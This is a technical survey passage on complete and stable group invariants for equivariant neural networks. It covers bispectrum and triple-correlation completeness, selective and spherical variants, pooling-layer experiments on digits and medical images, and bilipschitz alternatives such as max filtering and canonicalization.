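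A short proof for cyclic groups shows where the condition enters. Suppose $f$ and $f'$ have the same bispectrum and no $F(k)$ is zero. Define the ratios $u(k)=F'(k)/F(k)$. Comparing $B(0,0)$ gives $u(0)=1$, and comparing $B(0,k)$ shows that every $u(k)$ has length 1. Comparing the remaining entries gives

$$u(k+l)=u(k)\,u(l).$$

So $u(k)=u(1)^k$, and since frequencies wrap around after $n$, $u(1)^n=u(0)=1$. Therefore $u(1)=e^{-2\pi it/n}$ for some integer $t$. This is the factor that a shift by $t$ places produces, so $f'$ is $f$ shifted by $t$ places. When the Fourier coefficients are matrices, the ratio becomes $F_\rho^{-1}F'_\rho$, which exists only if $F_\rho$ is invertible, and the Tannaka duality theorem replaces the last step.

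The theorem applies to the feature map that enters the invariant layer, not to the input image. For example, a network with eight rotations and a filter as large as the image turns a 28 × 28 image into eight numbers per filter. Many different images give the same eight numbers, and no invariant computed from those numbers can tell those images apart.

A network with several filters loses more information if it computes a separate bispectrum for each feature map, as Mataigne and colleagues do. For example, two filters might both output (0, 1, 2) for one image, but output (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1) for another. The invariants are the same for both images, although no single shift turns one pair of outputs into the other. Each bispectrum discards the shift of its own feature map, so the network loses the orientation of one feature relative to the other. Triple products that mix coefficients from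 different filters would preserve this relative orientation, but the network would have to compute more products.

### Signals with vanishing coefficients

Prandi and Gauthier (2018), in *A semidiscrete version of the Citti-Petitot-Sarti model*, call an invariant weakly complete if it separates all signals outside a negligible set. Sanborn and Miolane argue that weak completeness is enough in practice, because noisy image data produce an exactly zero coefficient or an exactly singular matrix with probability zero.

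This argument does not account for symmetric filters. A half turn reverses the sign of the edge filter from the p4 example, so for any image the filter's four scores have the form $(a,b,-a,-b)$, and $F(0)$ and $F(2)$ are zero. Shifting the scores by two places turns $f$ into $-f$, which reverses the sign of every triple product. Since a shift cannot change the triple correlation, every entry of it must be zero. The score lists (3, 0, −3, 0) and (1, 2, −1, −2) therefore have the same triple correlation, although even the maximum distinguishes them (3 and 2).

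Applying the usual nonlinearity before the triple correlation solves the problem in this case. With negative scores set to zero, the lists become (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0), and $T(0,0)$ is 27 for the first and 9 for the second. Learned filters are also rarely exactly antisymmetric, but a nearly antisymmetric one still gives small coefficients, and rebuilding the signal requires dividing by them.

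*Unique Bispectrum Inversion for Signals with Finite Spectral/Temporal Support* (2021) considers signals whose coefficients vanish on one unbroken run of frequencies, such as all the high ones. The bispectrum still determines almost all of these signals, up to shifts and a few similar ambiguities. The nonzero coefficients are at consecutive frequencies, so the chain from one frequency to the next can remain intact.

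### Selecting a few entries

Rebuilding the list of three numbers took three of the nine bispectrum entries. For a cyclic group with $n$ elements, $n$ of the $n^2$ entries are enough, and these are $B(0,0)$, $B(0,1)$ and $B(1,k)$ for $k$ from 1 to $n-2$. Mataigne and colleagues extend this reduction to other finite groups and call the result the selective bispectrum.

The algorithm starts with the coefficients of the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every group element, and of one other representation. It then looks up which irreducible representations appear in the product of two that it already has. If the product contains a new one, the algorithm keeps the corresponding bispectrum matrix, which makes it possible to compute the new coefficient. It repeats this until no product contains a new representation.

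The 24 rotations of a cube have five irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The algorithm starts with one of size 3, whose product with itself contains the trivial representation, the one of size 2 and both of size 3. The product of the two representations of size 3 contains the remaining one, of size 1. The algorithm therefore keeps only four of the 25 bispectrum matrices. These four contain 1, 9, 81 and 81 numbers, a total of 172 compared with 576 for the full bispectrum.

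The number of entries grows in proportion to $|G|$ instead of $|G|^2$, but 172 is still about seven times the 24 values of the original signal. For the symmetries of a regular polygon, the factor is about four. The selective version can also be much faster to compute. *bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for these invariants and reports timings for a group of 1,024 cyclic shifts. On an Nvidia H100, the selective version took 0.14 milliseconds for a batch of 16 signals and the full version took 70 milliseconds.

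Mataigne and colleagues prove that the selected entries are complete for all finite commutative groups, the symmetry groups of regular polygons, and the symmetry group of a cube with or without reflections, again assuming invertible coefficients. The algorithm runs on any finite group, but a poor choice of the first representation can prevent it from reaching some coefficients. The proof for polygons shows that a valid starting matrix exists but does not give an easy way to compute it.

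A numerical check took three signals on a group of 30 shifts and used gradient descent to find signals with matching selective bispectra. Each search returned a shifted copy of the original, and the full bispectra matched as well.

Using only selected entries of the bispectrum makes the method more sensitive to Fourier coefficients that are zero. For four cyclic shifts, the lists (1, 2, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0, 3) both have $F(0)=6$ and $F(1)=0$. All selected entries except $B(0,0)$ contain $F(1)$ as a factor, so the selective bispectrum is the same for both lists. The full bispectrum also contains $B(0,2)=F(0)\,|F(2)|^2$, which is 24 for the first list and 216 for the second. Lists whose second half repeats the first arise whenever an image looks the same after a half turn and the filter sits at its centre. Adding a little noise makes $F(1)$ nonzero, but the entries that separate the two images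 are then very small.

### Rotating an image on a disk

The bispectrum defined so far applies to a signal on the group itself, with one value per rotation. An image consists of many rings around its centre, and a rotation turns them all by the same angle. A separate bispectrum for each ring would be invariant but would lose the angles of the rings relative to each other.

The disk bispectrum avoids this loss. It expands the image in disk harmonics, which are waves of the form $R_{n,k}(r)\,e^{in\theta}$. Here $n$ is the rotation frequency, and $k=1,2,\dots$ numbers the radial patterns available at that frequency. Rotating the image by $\varphi$ multiplies the coefficient $a_{n,k}$ by $e^{in\varphi}$, so the phases cancel in

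$$a_{n_1,k_1}\,a_{n_2,k_2}\,a^*_{n_1+n_2,k_3}$$

for any choice of radial patterns.

From these products, Lantow and Miolane (2025), in *Selective Disk Bispectrum*, keep

$$a_{0,1}^2\,a_{0,k}^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{1,1}\,a_{n,1}\,a_{n+1,k}^*,$$

one for each coefficient that has to be recovered. The reconstruction follows the same steps as before. The first product with $k=1$ gives $a_{0,1}$, which then gives the other coefficients of frequency 0. The second product with $n=0$ and $k=1$ gives the size of $a_{1,1}$, whose phase is the unknown rotation. The coefficients of frequency 2 follow from those of frequency 1, and so on. For an 8 × 8 image, the number of entries falls from 351 to 9, and for a 28 × 28 image from 152,025 to 97.

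This reconstruction is the first proof that the disk bispectrum is complete. It requires $a_{n,1}\neq0$ for every frequency $n$ below the highest, and the reconstruction recovers the image only down to the finest detail that the expansion includes. The disk bispectrum is invariant to rotations about the centre of the disk, but its values change if an object moves off centre.

An image that looks the same after a half turn violates the condition, because all its coefficients with odd $n$ are zero. Every selected product of the second kind contains $a_{1,1}$ and is therefore zero. Only the frequency-0 products remain, and these describe the average brightness at each radius. A perfectly symmetric letter S and its mirror image have the same averages and therefore the same selective disk bispectrum, although no rotation turns one into the other. For a handwritten S, $a_{1,1}$ is usually small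 but not zero.

### Signals on the sphere

For a panoramic image, or any other signal on the sphere, the Fourier coefficient of degree $\ell$ is a vector $\mathbf F_\ell$ with $2\ell+1$ entries. Writing the signal as a function on the rotation group turns this vector into a matrix with only one nonzero column. This matrix isn't invertible for any degree above 0. Mathe and colleagues note that Kakarala's theorem therefore doesn't apply.

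The bispectrum can still be defined, with one entry for each triple of degrees $(\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell)$. Clebsch–Gordan coefficients combine $\mathbf F_{\ell_1}$ and $\mathbf F_{\ell_2}$ into a vector of degree $\ell$, and the entry is the scalar product of that vector with $\mathbf F_\ell$. *Compactification of the Rigid Motions Group in Image Processing* (2021) states that these entries determine a real signal up to rotation if the signal has a highest degree $L$, called its band limit, and a nonzero part at every degree up to $L$.

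Counting shows that this claim is too strong. At band limit 2, a signal has 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 coefficients. A rotation has three angles, so specifying the signal's orbit takes 9 − 3 = 6 numbers. Mathe and colleagues prove that reordering a triple only rescales its entry, and that an entry is zero if two of its degrees are equal and the three add up to an odd number. These rules leave five entries at band limit 2 ((0,0,0), (0,1,1), (0,2,2), (1,1,2) and (2,2,2)), which is too few to determine six numbers. There are also too few entries at every band limit from 3 to 9. At band limit 9, 90 entries have to determine 97 numbers. At band limit 10, there are 121 entries for 118 numbers.

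This agrees with *Orbit recovery for spherical functions* (2025), which narrows a generic signal on one sphere to a finite list of orbits if the band limit is at least 10. It is still unknown whether the list contains only one orbit.

Signals in a volume are easier to recover because each of several concentric spheres provides a vector, and these vectors form a matrix. *Orbit recovery for band-limited functions* (2023) proves that the third-order invariants recover a generic signal if the number of spheres exceeds the band limit. The 2025 paper shows that three spheres are enough. Its algorithm also proceeds degree by degree, and it only has to solve linear equations to find the next degree from the lower ones.

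For a single sphere, Mathe and colleagues combine selected bispectrum entries with a second kind of invariant, the Clebsch–Gordan powers. These are degree-four polynomials that give the squared lengths of the combined vectors of degree $\ell$. At band limit 15, the construction uses 380 numbers (303 bispectrum entries and 77 powers), compared with 1,124 for the full bispectrum.

The size of the new invariant grows as $L^2$, while that of the full bispectrum grows as $L^3$. A smooth complete invariant needs at least $(L+1)^2-3$ numbers, or 253 at band limit $L = 15$, so none can grow more slowly than $L^2$. Without smoothness, a single real number could in principle label every orbit, but a network could not use it.

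The invariant must also separate a signal from its mirror image, which usually lies in a different orbit. The two have the same Clebsch–Gordan powers and the same bispectrum entries of even total degree. Entries of odd total degree change sign under reflection, but those with degrees up to 3 are all zero. The first that can be nonzero is (2,3,4), which the construction includes.

Mathe and colleagues conjecture that their invariant is complete for generic signals but have not proved it. They checked numerically, up to degree 100, that the lower degrees and the invariants locally determine the next degree. So no other signal close to the original has the same invariant values, but a distant one might.

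They therefore tried to rebuild signals from the 380 numbers alone. The targets were eight handwritten digits projected onto the sphere, each in two orientations, and 16 random signals. A solver started from random values, fitted degrees 0 to 4, and then added one degree at a time while readjusting all the earlier ones. It recovered all 32 targets up to rotation. The image errors were below 1 percent and no larger than the error that interpolation introduces when the result is rotated onto the target.

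The test is encouraging but small. Two orientations of one digit belong to the same orbit, so the test covered 24 different orbits, all at one band limit. It would also miss exceptional signals like those on which the cyclic and disk versions fail, because a random signal almost never has a zero coefficient.

Recovering a signal in practice also depends on the algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent from noise recovered only nine of the 16 digit images and none of the random signals. On the random signals it stalled with the invariants still about 7.5 percent off, so those failures came from a weak search and are not evidence that two orbits share the same invariants.

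## Complete invariants as pooling layers

A group-equivariant classifier usually ends by taking the maximum of each filter's scores over the group. Sanborn and Miolane replaced this step with the triple correlation, and Mataigne and colleagues later used the selective bispectrum instead. The rest of the network can stay almost the same, so both teams could test how much completeness helps by swapping the last layer and retraining.

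### Replacing the maximum

For both the score list (0, 1, 2) and its mirror image (0, 2, 1) from the previous section, max pooling passes 2 to the classifier. The triple correlation has nine entries but at most four distinct values, given by $T(0,0)$, $T(0,1)$, $T(0,2)$ and $T(1,2)$. These are 9, 2, 4 and 0 for the first list and 9, 4, 2 and 0 for the second. The layer computes these four entries for every filter and joins them into one long list, which a small fully connected network uses to choose the class.

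The main drawback is the length of this list. The triple correlation has up to $|G|(|G|+1)/2$ different entries per filter, and fewer if the group is commutative.

| Group | Maximum | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plane rotations | 1 | 8 (complex numbers) | 15 |
| 8 plane rotations with reflections | 1 | 53 | 136 |
| 24 rotations of a cube | 1 | 172 | 300 |

With 24 filters and the rotations of a cube, the classifier receives 7,200 numbers from the triple correlation and 24 from max pooling. The number of operations per filter grows as $|G|^3$ for the triple correlation and as $|G|$ for max pooling. The selective bispectrum needs about $|G|\log|G|$ operations if a fast Fourier transform exists for the group. When Mataigne and colleagues increased the number of plane rotations, training time grew linearly with max pooling and the selective bispectrum, and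 quadratically with the triple correlation.

### Small networks with matched parameters

Sanborn and Miolane trained pairs of small networks. Each network had one group convolution with 24 filters as large as the input, followed by the pooling layer and the fully connected classifier. The filters rotated but did not shift. The data were handwritten digits reduced to 16 × 16 pixels and ModelNet10, a set of 3D objects in ten classes, reduced to 10 × 10 × 10 cells.

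The triple correlation was more accurate on all four tasks. On rotated digits, accuracy rose from 95.23 to 96.53 percent, and on digits both rotated and reflected, from 92.17 to 93.06 percent. On the three-dimensional objects, the gain was 1.84 percentage points with the rotations of a cube and 3.49 points when the group also included reflections. These are averages over four training runs. On rotated digits, the standard deviation was about 0.16 points, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance.

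The way the experiment matched parameters probably put max pooling at a disadvantage. A complete invariant outputs more numbers than max pooling, so the first fully connected layer after it needs more weights. To match this, Sanborn and Miolane widened that layer in the max-pooling networks from 64 units to 275 for rotated digits and to 20,000 for objects with rotations and reflections. But the layer still received only 24 numbers, and extra filters might have been a better use of the parameters.

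Mataigne and colleagues found that the number of filters does matter. With two filters, max pooling classified fewer than 60 percent of the transformed digits correctly, while both complete layers stayed above 85 percent. Max pooling caught up as the number of filters increased. They also tested handwritten letters, which have 26 classes, and averaged each result over ten runs:

| Data | Filters | Average | Maximum | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
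|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated | 24 | 74% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits, rotated and reflected | 4 | 60% | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| Letters, rotated | 24 | 40% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| Letters, rotated and reflected | 20 | 38% | 71% | 74% | 79% |

The maxima of many different filters together can distinguish many more images than a single maximum. If the image and the filters are black and white with $N$ pixels, each maximum is a whole number from 0 to $N$, so $K$ filters can in principle separate $(N+1)^K$ classes.

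The selective bispectrum was one to five points less accurate than the triple correlation, although both are complete. A complete invariant contains the information, but a small classifier may still fail to extract it. Mataigne and colleagues suspect that the redundant entries of the triple correlation make the information easier to extract.

### The search for metamers

Metamers are inputs that look different but produce the same internal representation in a network. To search for them, Sanborn and Miolane picked 100 digits as targets, started from random images, and adjusted the pixels until the representation just before the classifier matched that of a target.

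For every target, searches with max pooling found metamers that looked nothing like the target, whereas searches with the triple correlation always ended in the target's orbit, at a transformed copy of the same digit.

The test comes from *Bispectral Neural Networks* (Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues, 2023). The designer doesn't specify the group in advance. Instead, the network keeps the triple products of the bispectrum and learns the Fourier transform, and with it the group, from transformed examples. The method works for compact commutative groups, such as plane rotations or wrap-around shifts, but not for rotations in space. Here too, all the inputs that matched a target's representation were transformed copies of the target, while an equivariant network with max pooling had many metamers unrelated to the target.

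Sanborn and Miolane present their result as resistance to "invariance-based adversarial attacks", and Mataigne and colleagues also describe their own search as a test against adversarial attacks. But Sanborn and Miolane's evidence is the metamer search, and they ran no pixel attacks. A metamer search can change the image by any amount and looks for an unchanged representation, whereas a pixel attack can make only small changes and looks for a different class. Ordinary classifiers can fail in both ways, but completeness addresses only the first.

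A complete layer could even make pixel attacks easier, because completeness does not limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The triple correlation multiplies three scores, so raising every score by 10 percent raises every entry by 33 percent.

### What the layer still discards

Computing a separate invariant for each filter loses the rotation of one feature map relative to another, as the previous section showed. For example, the layer gives the same output when two filters have the score lists (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2) as when they have (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0), although no single shift applied to both lists turns the first pair into the second.

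The layer is therefore invariant to much more than the group. With 24 filters and eight rotations, there are $8^{24}$ ways to turn the channels separately, and only eight of them turn every channel by the same rotation. A typical set of scores gives the same output as sets from about $8^{23}$, or $6\times10^{20}$, different orbits. So the network as a whole does not have a complete invariant, even though each channel does.

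Comparing channels would fix this. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives 5 for the first pair and 2 for the second, and shifting both lists by the same amount leaves this sum unchanged. For a cyclic group, the product $F_1(1)\,F_j^*(1)$ of Fourier coefficients from channels 1 and $j$ determines their relative shift exactly, provided neither coefficient is zero, so only one extra complex number per additional channel would then be needed. Sanborn and Miolane acknowledge that their layer treats channels separately and say it could in principle be combined with existing methods that pool across channels.

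Information is also lost before the pooling layer. In the network for rotated digits, 24 filters at eight rotations give 192 scores for an image of 256 pixels. This network has no nonlinearity before the triple correlation, so the scores depend linearly on the pixels, and at least 64 linearly independent patterns can be added to an image without changing any score. Adding one produces an exact metamer of the original image, which is almost never a rotated copy of it.

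The search found no metamers outside the orbit, perhaps because the patterns that the filters miss are hard to see. Plain gradient descent changes an image only in directions that affect the scores, so any such pattern in the random starting image would remain in the result. If the starting noise was faint, the result would still look like a clean rotated digit.

The searches probably never ended at images with separately turned channels because the filters overlap enough that few such images, if any, exist. If the 192 rotated filters were linearly independent, every combination of scores would come from some image, including the combinations with channels turned separately. These vastly outnumber the correct combinations, so a search from a random start would almost always end at one of them, yet every search ended in the target's orbit. In the network with reflections, 384 scores come from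 256 pixels, so at least 128 of the scores are determined by the others.

This protection depends on the filters the network learns, and it could disappear with fewer filters or larger images. Mataigne and colleagues state the test for a single filter and treat matching the filter's scores as equivalent to matching the image. With one filter and eight rotations, this equivalence fails because eight numbers can't determine 256 pixels. Their search over signals on a group of 30 shifts therefore supports completeness for the scores but not for images.

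A further gap arises for networks whose filters shift as well as rotate. Prandi and Gauthier show that when an equivariant map turns an image into a function of position and rotation, the function's Fourier coefficients are never invertible, even with noise in the data. They therefore leave open whether the bispectrum separates generic images in this setting, and instead centre each image and compute a larger set of invariants.

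### Tests on medical images

Mathe and colleagues tested the selective bispectrum in deeper networks on two medical imaging datasets. PatchCamelyon contains about 327,000 small images of lymph node tissue and is used for detecting metastatic cancer. OrganMNIST3D contains 1,742 abdominal CT volumes showing 11 kinds of organ, 971 of them for training. The networks for PatchCamelyon used eight rotations of the plane, and those for OrganMNIST3D used the 24 rotations of a cube. The researchers trained the equivariant networks on images in their original orientation and tested them on images turned by every rotation in the group.

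On PatchCamelyon, the choice of pooling layer made no measurable difference to the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one. The bispectrum reached an AUC of 0.933, and no competing method was significantly better at any training-set size. However, each method was trained only three to five times, and with three runs only gaps of about 0.025 or more can be detected reliably.

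On OrganMNIST3D, accuracy averaged over ten runs was 78.54 percent with the bispectrum and 73.56 percent with max pooling, a difference of about 30 of the 610 test volumes. The bispectral network had more parameters (463,000 compared with 374,000), but size doesn't explain the result, since it also beat a max-pooling network with 6 million parameters by 2.6 points. The bispectral network did better with 500 training examples than max pooling did with all 971.

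The advantage disappeared with 250 or fewer training examples, where the difference ranged from −0.3 to +1.6 points and was never significant. In the widest networks, it shrank to 1.6 points and was also not significant, which fits the earlier finding that max pooling catches up when it has more filters. Mathe and colleagues suggest that the bispectrum helped more with organs than with tissue because the group is larger, so the maximum keeps one of 24 scores for the organs, compared with one of eight for the tissue.

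The gain also depended on the order of two steps in the classifier. The final design passes the bispectrum through a learned linear layer before setting negative values to zero. An alternative design set negative values to zero first, which erased every negative bispectrum entry and so destroyed completeness. In a comparison with three runs each, the alternative reached 73.6 percent at the smallest size, close to max pooling's 73.1 percent, while the final design reached 78.6 percent. Mathe and colleagues chose the design using validation data, but they compared four designs for the bispectrum and only one for each competitor, which may have slightly favored the bispectrum.

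None of these networks is close to the best published results. Other equivariant networks of similar or smaller size reach 86.6 to 87.9 percent on OrganMNIST3D, and a p4m network from 2018 reached an AUC of 0.963 on PatchCamelyon. The experiments compare pooling layers within one simple design, and changing the pooling layer might improve a better network less.

### Invariants computed on the image itself

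The bispectrum can also replace the equivariant layers. Mathe and colleagues projected handwritten digits onto a sphere, computed 380 spherical invariants directly from each image and passed them to a small fully connected network. Lantow and Miolane's disk bispectrum is also computed from the image rather than from filter scores. When the image has only one channel, no relative orientation between channels can be lost. However, the invariants ignore detail finer than the band limit, and their completeness on the sphere is still a conjecture.

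After training only on unrotated digits, the network classified 95.8 percent of randomly rotated test digits correctly, with no loss of accuracy compared with unrotated ones. The accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same digits fell from 99.1 percent on unrotated digits to 13.4 percent on rotated ones, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes.

Comparing the power spectrum with the bispectrum is the cleanest test of completeness in these experiments, because the two are equally invariant but the power spectrum discards the relative phases. The power spectrum reached only 77.7 percent accuracy. Enlarging its classifier to 550,000 parameters raised this to just 80.1 percent, since a larger classifier cannot recover the discarded information. The bispectrum reached 94.1 percent with a classifier of 25,000 parameters.

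Learned equivariant networks were slightly more accurate than the bispectral classifier. A spherical convolutional network of the kind Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2018 reached 96.1 percent on the rotated digits, but its difference from the bispectrum was not statistically significant. A network built from Clebsch–Gordan products scored 0.25 points higher than the bispectrum, which was a statistically significant difference. The bispectral classifier was about four times faster than the spherical network and 364 times faster than the Clebsch–Gordan network.

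With less training data, the learned spherical network outperformed the bispectrum, by 13.0 points with 100 training examples and by 1.3 points with 12,500. The Clebsch–Gordan network trailed the bispectrum by 17.3 points with 100 examples, so learned equivariant features do not always need less data than fixed invariants. Mathe and colleagues advise against the bispectrum when the relevant symmetry is unknown or involves several groups, because each version of the layer is invariant to one specific group.

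## Other ways to separate orbits, and their stability

A complete invariant may map two different orbits to outputs so close that noise hides the difference. A practical invariant should therefore also roughly preserve distances between orbits. It should change continuously with the signal and have few outputs.

The distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between their members:

$$d([x],[y])=\min_{g\in G}\|x-gy\|.$$

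For (0, 1, 2) and its mirror image (0, 2, 1), it is $\sqrt2$. An invariant $f$ is bilipschitz if there are positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that, for all signals,

$$a\,d([x],[y])\le\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le b\,d([x],[y]).$$

The ratio $b/a$ for the best possible constants is the distortion of $f$. A distortion of 1 means $f$ preserves the distances up to an overall scale. Every invariant with a positive $a$ is complete, but the converse can fail, as *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) points out.

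### Why the bispectrum is fragile

The triple correlation and the bispectrum are cubic, so no constant $b$ works for all signals. The lower bound fails too, even for signals of equal length. For example, the orbits of (0.9, 1, 1.1) and its mirror image (0.9, 1.1, 1) are 0.14 apart. The entry $T(0,1)$ is 2.999 for the first signal and 3.001 for the second, and no other entry differs by more. Shrinking the deviations from 1 by a factor of 10 shrinks the distance between the orbits by the same factor, but shrinks the difference between the outputs by a factor of 1,000.

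This happens because both signals are close to (1, 1, 1), which every shift leaves unchanged. Let $v$ be a small deviation from (1, 1, 1) whose entries sum to zero. A smooth invariant changes by the same amount whether we add $v$ or either of its two shifted copies to (1, 1, 1). To first order, these three changes add up to the change from adding all three deviations together. The three deviations sum to zero because the entries of $v$ do, so the first-order change from $v$ is zero.

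*Invariant Shape Analysis of Surfaces with Spherical Topology* (2026) extends this argument to polynomial invariants of surfaces. Near a shape with extra symmetry, orbits at distance $\varepsilon$ can have outputs only about $\varepsilon^2$ apart, and the outputs of some mirror pairs are even closer. *Complete set of translation invariant measurements with Lipschitz bounds* (2019) finds the same reduction from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2$ among signals of length 1.

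The divisions needed to rebuild the signal magnify errors further. For (0.9, 1, 1.1), the step that recovers $F(2)$ divides $B(1,1)$ by $F(1)^2$, which has magnitude 0.03. An error of 0.001 in $B(1,1)$ becomes an error of 0.033 in $F(2)$, whose true magnitude is 0.17. In a longer signal, the error would carry over to all later coefficients. Lantow and Miolane cite an inversion algorithm that tolerates noise better, but no algorithm can recover a difference that the noise has hidden.

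### Max filtering

Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022), in *Group-invariant max filtering*, compare the signal with a template $z$ and keep the best match over the group:

$$\langle\!\langle [z],[x]\rangle\!\rangle=\max_{g\in G}\,\langle z,gx\rangle.$$

With the template (0, 1, 2), the signal (0, 1, 2) has matches of 5, 2 and 2 at its three shifts, and the signal (0, 2, 1) has matches of 4, 4 and 1. The max filter therefore returns 5 for the first signal and 4 for the second. A convolutional filter followed by a maximum over all positions computes the same values.

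Max pooling can therefore be complete if the network has enough filters. For a finite group acting on signals of $d$ numbers, $2d$ generic templates separate all orbits. For quarter turns of a 16 × 16 image, that is 512 templates, each the size of the image, whereas the digit networks of Sanborn and Miolane had 24 filters.

A counting argument explains the number $2d$. A template gives $x$ and $y$ the same score only if it is perpendicular to $x-gy$ for some $g$, so each template imposes one condition on the pairs it fails to separate. A pair has $2d$ coordinates, or $2d-1$ if we ignore its overall scale. $2d$ generic templates therefore impose more conditions than there are free coordinates, so no pair from different orbits satisfies them all.

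A max filter's score grows in proportion to the signal and changes by at most $\|z\|$ times the distance between orbits. Finding a lower bound was harder. Cahill and colleagues proved one for random templates, but for quarter turns of a 16 × 16 image their theorem requires about 415,000 templates and guarantees only that the distortion is below about 1.5 million. They asked whether every complete set of max filters is bilipschitz.

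Tsoukanis (2026), in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*, gives two proofs that it is. For a finite group, any complete invariant is bilipschitz if it is continuous, piecewise linear and scales in proportion to the signal. If we measure distances by adding up absolute differences, both the distance between orbits and the distance between outputs are piecewise linear. They are zero for exactly the same pairs of signals, and because they have finitely many linear pieces, neither can approach zero like the square of the other. This argument does not give the size of the distortion.

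The templates don't have to be random. *Tropical Invariants for Permutation Group Actions* (2025) gives an explicit bilipschitz construction, although it may need many outputs.

### How small the distortion can be

For groups generated by reflections, Tsoukanis calculated the distortion that random max filters approach as the number of templates grows. If the group can reverse the sign of each coordinate separately, the limit is

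$$\sqrt{1+\frac{2d}{\pi-2}},$$

or about 13 for 100 coordinates. For permutations of $d$ numbers, it grows as $d^{3/2}$.

These values are far from the best possible. Sorting a list of numbers is invariant to permutations and has a distortion of 1. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory*, show how a linear map can turn max filter scores into a sorted list. For three numbers, the templates (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) give the largest number, the sum of the largest two and the sum of all three. The sorted list is then the first score, the second minus the first, and the third minus the second. Networks usually have a learned linear layer after pooling, so training could in principle find such a map.

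For some groups, no invariant can have a distortion of 1. For $r$ equally spaced rotations acting on a point in the plane, the distortion is at least $r\sin(\pi/2r)$, which is 1.41 for half turns and 1.56 for eight rotations. If the group only reverses the sign of the whole signal, the minimum is also 1.41, but max filters alone can't get below 1.66. Cahill and colleagues proved that in both cases, max filters followed by a linear map can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, though getting closer may require more templates. Their numerical results suggest this holds for other groups too.

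*Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) left open whether any invariant for all shifts of infinitely long sequences has finite distortion. *A sphere obstruction for the Hilbert shift quotient* (2026) proves that none does, even if the invariant can have infinitely many outputs and the signals are restricted to norm 1. Digital images have finitely many pixels, so this result doesn't rule out invariants with finite distortion for their wrap-around shifts.

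### Distributions of template responses

A max filter keeps only the best match. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) keep the whole distribution of matches, for instance as a histogram. Transforming the image only reorders the matches, so their distribution is invariant. In the example above, the matches 5, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 1 have the same mean but different histograms.

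The matches with one template are the projections of the orbit onto one direction, and the projections onto all directions together determine the orbit. The distributions for all possible templates are therefore complete, which this theory calls "selective". A real system can use only a limited number of templates. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) derives invariance from the uniform measure on the group and selectivity from a probabilistic argument.

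A system of this kind can learn without a formula for the group. It stores a template together with transformed copies, such as successive views of a moving object, and compares new images with all of them. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex learns this way and so needs few labelled examples. They conjecture that invariance greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but say this has been proved only in specific cases.

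Sorting the matches keeps the same information as counting them in histogram bins, and sorting is piecewise linear. If the group is finite and there are enough templates to separate all orbits, the map from orbits to sorted lists is bilipschitz by the theorem in Tsoukanis.

### Random separating invariants

In *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning*, Dym and Gortler (2022) apply the counting argument to many other invariants. They start with a family of invariants with adjustable weights, where some choice of weights separates any given pair of orbits. Under mild conditions, $2D+1$ invariants with random weights then separate all orbits, where $D$ is the dimension of the data. If the images lie on a low-dimensional surface, $D$ can be much smaller than the number of pixels.

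For an unordered cloud of points, each invariant projects the points onto a random direction, sorts the resulting numbers and adds them up with random weights. A cloud of 1,024 points in space has 3,072 coordinates, so 6,145 invariants are enough to separate orbits. Earlier theoretical constructions used more than 180 million polynomials.

Only $D+1$ random invariants are needed if they are allowed to fail on a negligible set of inputs. Allowing these failures can also make computation much easier. For example, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that distinguishes all graphs up to relabelling, but generic graphs are easy to distinguish. However, Dym and Gortler warn that a particular dataset may lie entirely within the negligible set.

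Invariants that separate orbits can still have high distortion. The sorting-based invariants are piecewise linear and therefore bilipschitz, but according to results that Tsoukanis cites, their distortion for $n$ points in two or more dimensions is at least of order $\sqrt n$. For rotations, Dym and Gortler use polynomials such as squared lengths, which have the same weakness near symmetric inputs as the bispectrum.

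### Canonicalization

A program can also move every input to a standard pose before passing it to an ordinary network. This gives a complete invariant with no more numbers than the input. For the three cyclic shifts of three numbers, for example, the program could shift the largest number to the front. This turns (0, 1, 2) into (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) into (2, 1, 0).

The problem arises when the two largest numbers are nearly equal. The rule leaves (1.01, 0, 1) as it is but turns the nearly identical signal (1, 0, 1.01) into (1.01, 1, 0). So a slight change to the input can greatly change what the network receives.

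No rule for choosing the standard pose can avoid such jumps. Suppose we gradually change a signal into a shifted copy of itself without passing through a constant signal. If the standard pose changed continuously, the rule would have to apply the same shift throughout, since switching to another would cause a jump. But the original and the shifted copy need different shifts to reach the same pose.

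*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) uses topology to prove that continuous canonicalization is also impossible for rotations of point clouds in two or more dimensions, if there are at least as many points as dimensions, and for reorderings of two or more points with at least two coordinates each. Sorting a list of single numbers is continuous, so the impossibility depends on how the group acts.

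Averaging the network's output over a few poses doesn't generally make it continuous. For reordering $n$ points in two or more dimensions, an unweighted average is continuous only if it includes all $n!$ orders, and for plane rotations no finite number of poses is enough. Dym and colleagues instead use weighted averages. In the plane, for example, a program can rotate the whole set so that each point in turn lies on the horizontal axis. It gives a pose less weight the closer that point is to the centre, so a pose has almost no weight when a small movement of its point could change it abruptly. In three dimensions, their construction needs up to $n(n-1)$ poses, or 9,900 for 100 points.

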